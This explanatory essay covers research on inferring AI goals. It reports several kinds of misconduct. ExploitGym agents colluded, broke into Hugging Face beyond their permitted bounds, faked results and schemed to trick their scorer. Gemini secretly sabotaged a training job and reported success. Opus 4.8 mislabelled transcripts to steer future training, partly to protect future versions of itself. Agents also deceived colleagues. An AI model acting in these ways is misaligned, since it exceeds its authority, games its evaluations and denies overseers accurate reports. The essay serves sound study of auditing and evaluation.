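People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI agent to investigate 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers instilled the behaviours through either example conversations or documents describing them, and then trained the models in one of two ways not to admit to them.

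The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The table gives some of the success rates:

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| also transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| also a tool that steers the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
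| also a tool that has the model write many user messages | 53.2% |
| also a tool that has the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |

How a model was trained mattered as much as which tools the investigator used. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest type of model and 22.2% with the hardest. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had received the more effective training against admitting it.

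Some tools made the investigator perform worse. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. When given Petri's transcripts, it spent many of its questions on ideas such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised otherwise, and missed behaviours it would normally have found.

A clue also helps little if the investigator doesn't think of the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. A tool that reads the model's internal activity picked up features related to programming contest formats, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never looked for the cheating. The investigator did better with a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, an AI company. When that model wrote user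 messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 29 of 32 runs.

Every model tested had a planted behaviour, so these rates don't show how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none. Several of the behaviours, such as becoming more cheerful as a conversation goes on, are habits rather than goals. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the narrow training used to plant behaviours may leave traces that make them easier to find than behaviours that arise by accident.

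### What the agents that broke into Hugging Face wanted

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had planted a goal in them. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting one specified flaw in a program. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the break-in.

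According to an early account in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, as well as more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to understand the program that would score their work so that they could trick it.

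The best evidence for this reading is that the agents didn't need to steal the flags, because they had worked out how to generate them within hours of making contact. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed the scorer would check how they had obtained a flag and fail them for cheating. Many also believed, often correctly, that their target couldn't be exploited through the specified flaw, so there was no proper solution to steal.

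This resembles Ward and colleagues' guarantee test. An agent that only wanted the flag would have had no reason to continue once it could generate one. The agents continued, so they were not acting only to get the flag.

As with Louis and his uncle, the test works only if the observer takes into account what the agents believed. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how the agents got their flags, so they could have earned full marks by submitting the ones they had generated. An observer who knew this but not what the agents believed would struggle to explain why they broke in. The case also clearly shows how performance can hide an agent's goal, because the agents that cheated would have got the same scores as agents that had solved the task.

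The agents' earlier activity supports the same conclusion. By 10 July, the day before the break-in, most of their messages were about ways to trick the scorer, such as tampering with the records they expected it to read.

METR also had AI systems classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. They found that 97 agents were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. Since nearly all the agents had both interests, the conclusion depends on which one mattered more. The AI systems judged that the scorer was the main interest for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%.

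METR acknowledges that this is uncertain. Its staff didn't check the classifications in detail, and they think the two main motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want other agents' records for some reason other than finding a solution. They had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. It often accepted an agent's point of view uncritically, and the staff can't rule out that it misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained results the agents had faked, though all the fakes the staff found were small tests.

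The agents presumably tried to understand the scorer for some further purpose, most obviously to get a passing score. But some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that would help the others, which they described in their reasoning as helping their peers or the collective. OpenAI may have encouraged this, since one researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in some cases.

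Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds, so the break-in was not a misunderstanding about what the task allowed. One agent decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. METR described what the agents were after but did not investigate how training had produced this behaviour.

### Motives in simulated workplaces

Lynch and colleagues looked for similar conflicts in simulations, where they could run the same situation many times. They inferred a model's motive from what it seemed to believe, what else it could have done, its written reasoning, and how its behaviour changed in similar runs. They treated the reasoning with caution because it may not reflect what drove the model's behaviour.

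In one simulation, a research team told Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to run a training experiment that it had objected to. Gemini reasoned that if it cancelled the job, the team would notice and restart it. It secretly changed the job so that the disputed part had no effect, then reported that the run had succeeded. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked specific questions. The change is hard to explain as an accident, because Gemini had considered stopping the job openly and decided against it.

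Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. Eleven other models faced the same situation 20 times each. Most of them sometimes blocked or changed the job and told the team, but the eleven models hid an intervention in only one of their 220 runs.

Another simulation shows how little a single run can reveal about motive. GPT-5.5 helped the founder of a failed company mislead investors and removed a suspicious payment to him from the records. It never mentioned fraud. In similar runs, it recognised the problem and either refused or secretly warned the investors. This shows that GPT-5.5 could recognise the fraud, but not that it did so in the first run. An auditor looking only for a hidden goal could also miss this kind of harm, because the model may have had no aim beyond doing what the founder asked.

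In the most informative test of motive, which is also much simpler, Lynch and colleagues showed models transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction, and asked them to label whether it had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time when told that developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train future models not to behave that way, but 3.3% of the time when told that they would use those labelled "compliant" instead.

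If Opus 4.8 had been careless or had misread the transcripts, it should have made about as many mistakes in both versions. The difference suggests it chose the label partly for its effect on future models. In the transcripts, the other model had refused to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems, and Opus 4.8 apparently chose the label to preserve such refusals.

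Part of the effect came from vaguely defined labels, as some models argued that a justified refusal counted as compliance with a higher rule. When the researchers defined the labels strictly, Opus 4.8 was right 92.2% of the time. But when they kept the vague definition and added the option of declining to label, it still chose the wrong label 16.7% of the time.

The test also doesn't show what Opus 4.8 ultimately wanted. Some of its reasoning was about protecting future versions of itself, and some was about not discouraging AI systems from refusing harmful requests. Models from other companies made far fewer such errors, but the researchers chose transcripts about values that Claude models often defend. The result therefore doesn't show that the other models would label honestly when their own values were at stake.

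### Are mental terms justified?

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers are too quick to describe AI behaviour in mental terms. It compares earlier studies of "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues a goal its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

Those researchers lived with their animals, interpreted the signs themselves and reported the most impressive examples. The psychologist Herbert Terrace at first had similar hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim. When he recorded and counted everything Nim signed, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. He also proposed that Nim made signs more or less at random until he got what he wanted. Nim's "sentence" of 16 signs was a repeated request for an orange.

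Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in research on scheming: reliance on striking anecdotes, missing control conditions and no clear account of what would count as evidence. In one study they describe, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs and then observed it disabling oversight, but the model may just have been following the instruction. Summerfield and colleagues want better evidence because they take the risk seriously, and they don't conclude that AI systems can't scheme.

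The usual reply, from Dennett, is that a goal is worth attributing to a system if doing so helps us predict what the system does next better than a more mundane explanation would. This reply is only as good as the predictions, and their accuracy varies across the recent studies.

The labelling experiment is good evidence of a goal. If Opus 4.8 wanted to preserve refusals, reversing the consequence should remove most of the errors, and it did. The sabotage simulation is weaker evidence, because the researchers had written Gemini's earlier objections into the story. Gemini may partly have been continuing the role they gave it. But the other models got the same story and almost never hid what they did, so the story alone doesn't explain Gemini's concealment.

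A more ordinary explanation for the behaviour of the agents at Hugging Face is that they copied one another. Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the agents that had been exchanging messages for some time quickly joined, often without much thought about how it would help them. Copying explains why so many joined, but not what the first ones were looking for. Someone who had read only the messages from before the break-in could have predicted that the agents would be interested in the scorer. METR didn't test its interpretation this way, because it formed its view after seeing the whole record.

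Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) try to avoid the dispute in *Trilemma* by defining deception through behaviour. In their simulated company, AI agents divide up work for four employees. Two of the employees have told colleagues in private messages that they won't work with a third, Bob, because of harassment, and their agents have read the messages. Another agent keeps asking for reasons. Neither employee's agent can be honest, keep the secret and get its employee away from Bob all at once.

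In the main results, 135 agents tried to avoid Bob, and 107 of them gave false or misleading reasons, such as claiming that their employee was better suited to the other task. Taraz and colleagues check these claims against the messages and calendars each agent had read. They do not label intention, and they treat the agent's written reasoning only as supporting evidence.

This makes the labels easier to check, but they still depend on the agent's goals. Under this definition, an agent deceives only if it tries to create a false belief in a systematic, goal-directed way, and a false claim counts only if it helps the agent get the result it wants. An observer no longer has to claim that the agent knows it is lying, but still has to infer that it is trying to avoid Bob.

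### When a model recognises a test

All of this evidence is weaker if the model can recognise a test. A model that behaves well only during tests gets the same results as one that always behaves well, so passing doesn't help the evaluator tell them apart.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful goal (the numbers are invented). A model with such a goal would reveal it in half of the tests it didn't recognise and in none of those it did, and a harmless model would pass every test. The table shows the probability of a harmful goal after ten clean tests:

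| Share of tests the model recognises | Probability of a harmful goal |
|---|---|
| none | 0.01% |
| 80% | 3.7% |
| all | 10% |

Models sometimes recognise tests. Summerfield and colleagues cite a study in which models, when asked, were good at telling test conversations from real ones. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so discarding the runs in which it voices suspicion doesn't solve the problem. Lynch and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers suppressed the internal activity representing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. The model's rate of blackmail in a simulated office rose from 0% to about 7%, so the original 0% apparently depended partly on the model recognising the test.

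A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is, if it takes the situation for a story and plays the villain. Gemini sabotaged the most and also suspected a test most often, in 12 of 20 runs. It hid its sabotage in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. These numbers are too small to show whether its suspicion made any difference.

Records from real use avoid some of these problems, but a model can be wrong about real situations too. Taraz and colleagues mention a UK AI Security Institute report on agents that acted on the real internet and affected real people. The agents repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation and explained away the evidence that they weren't. To infer what such an agent would do to real people, an observer also has to know whether it believed the people were real.
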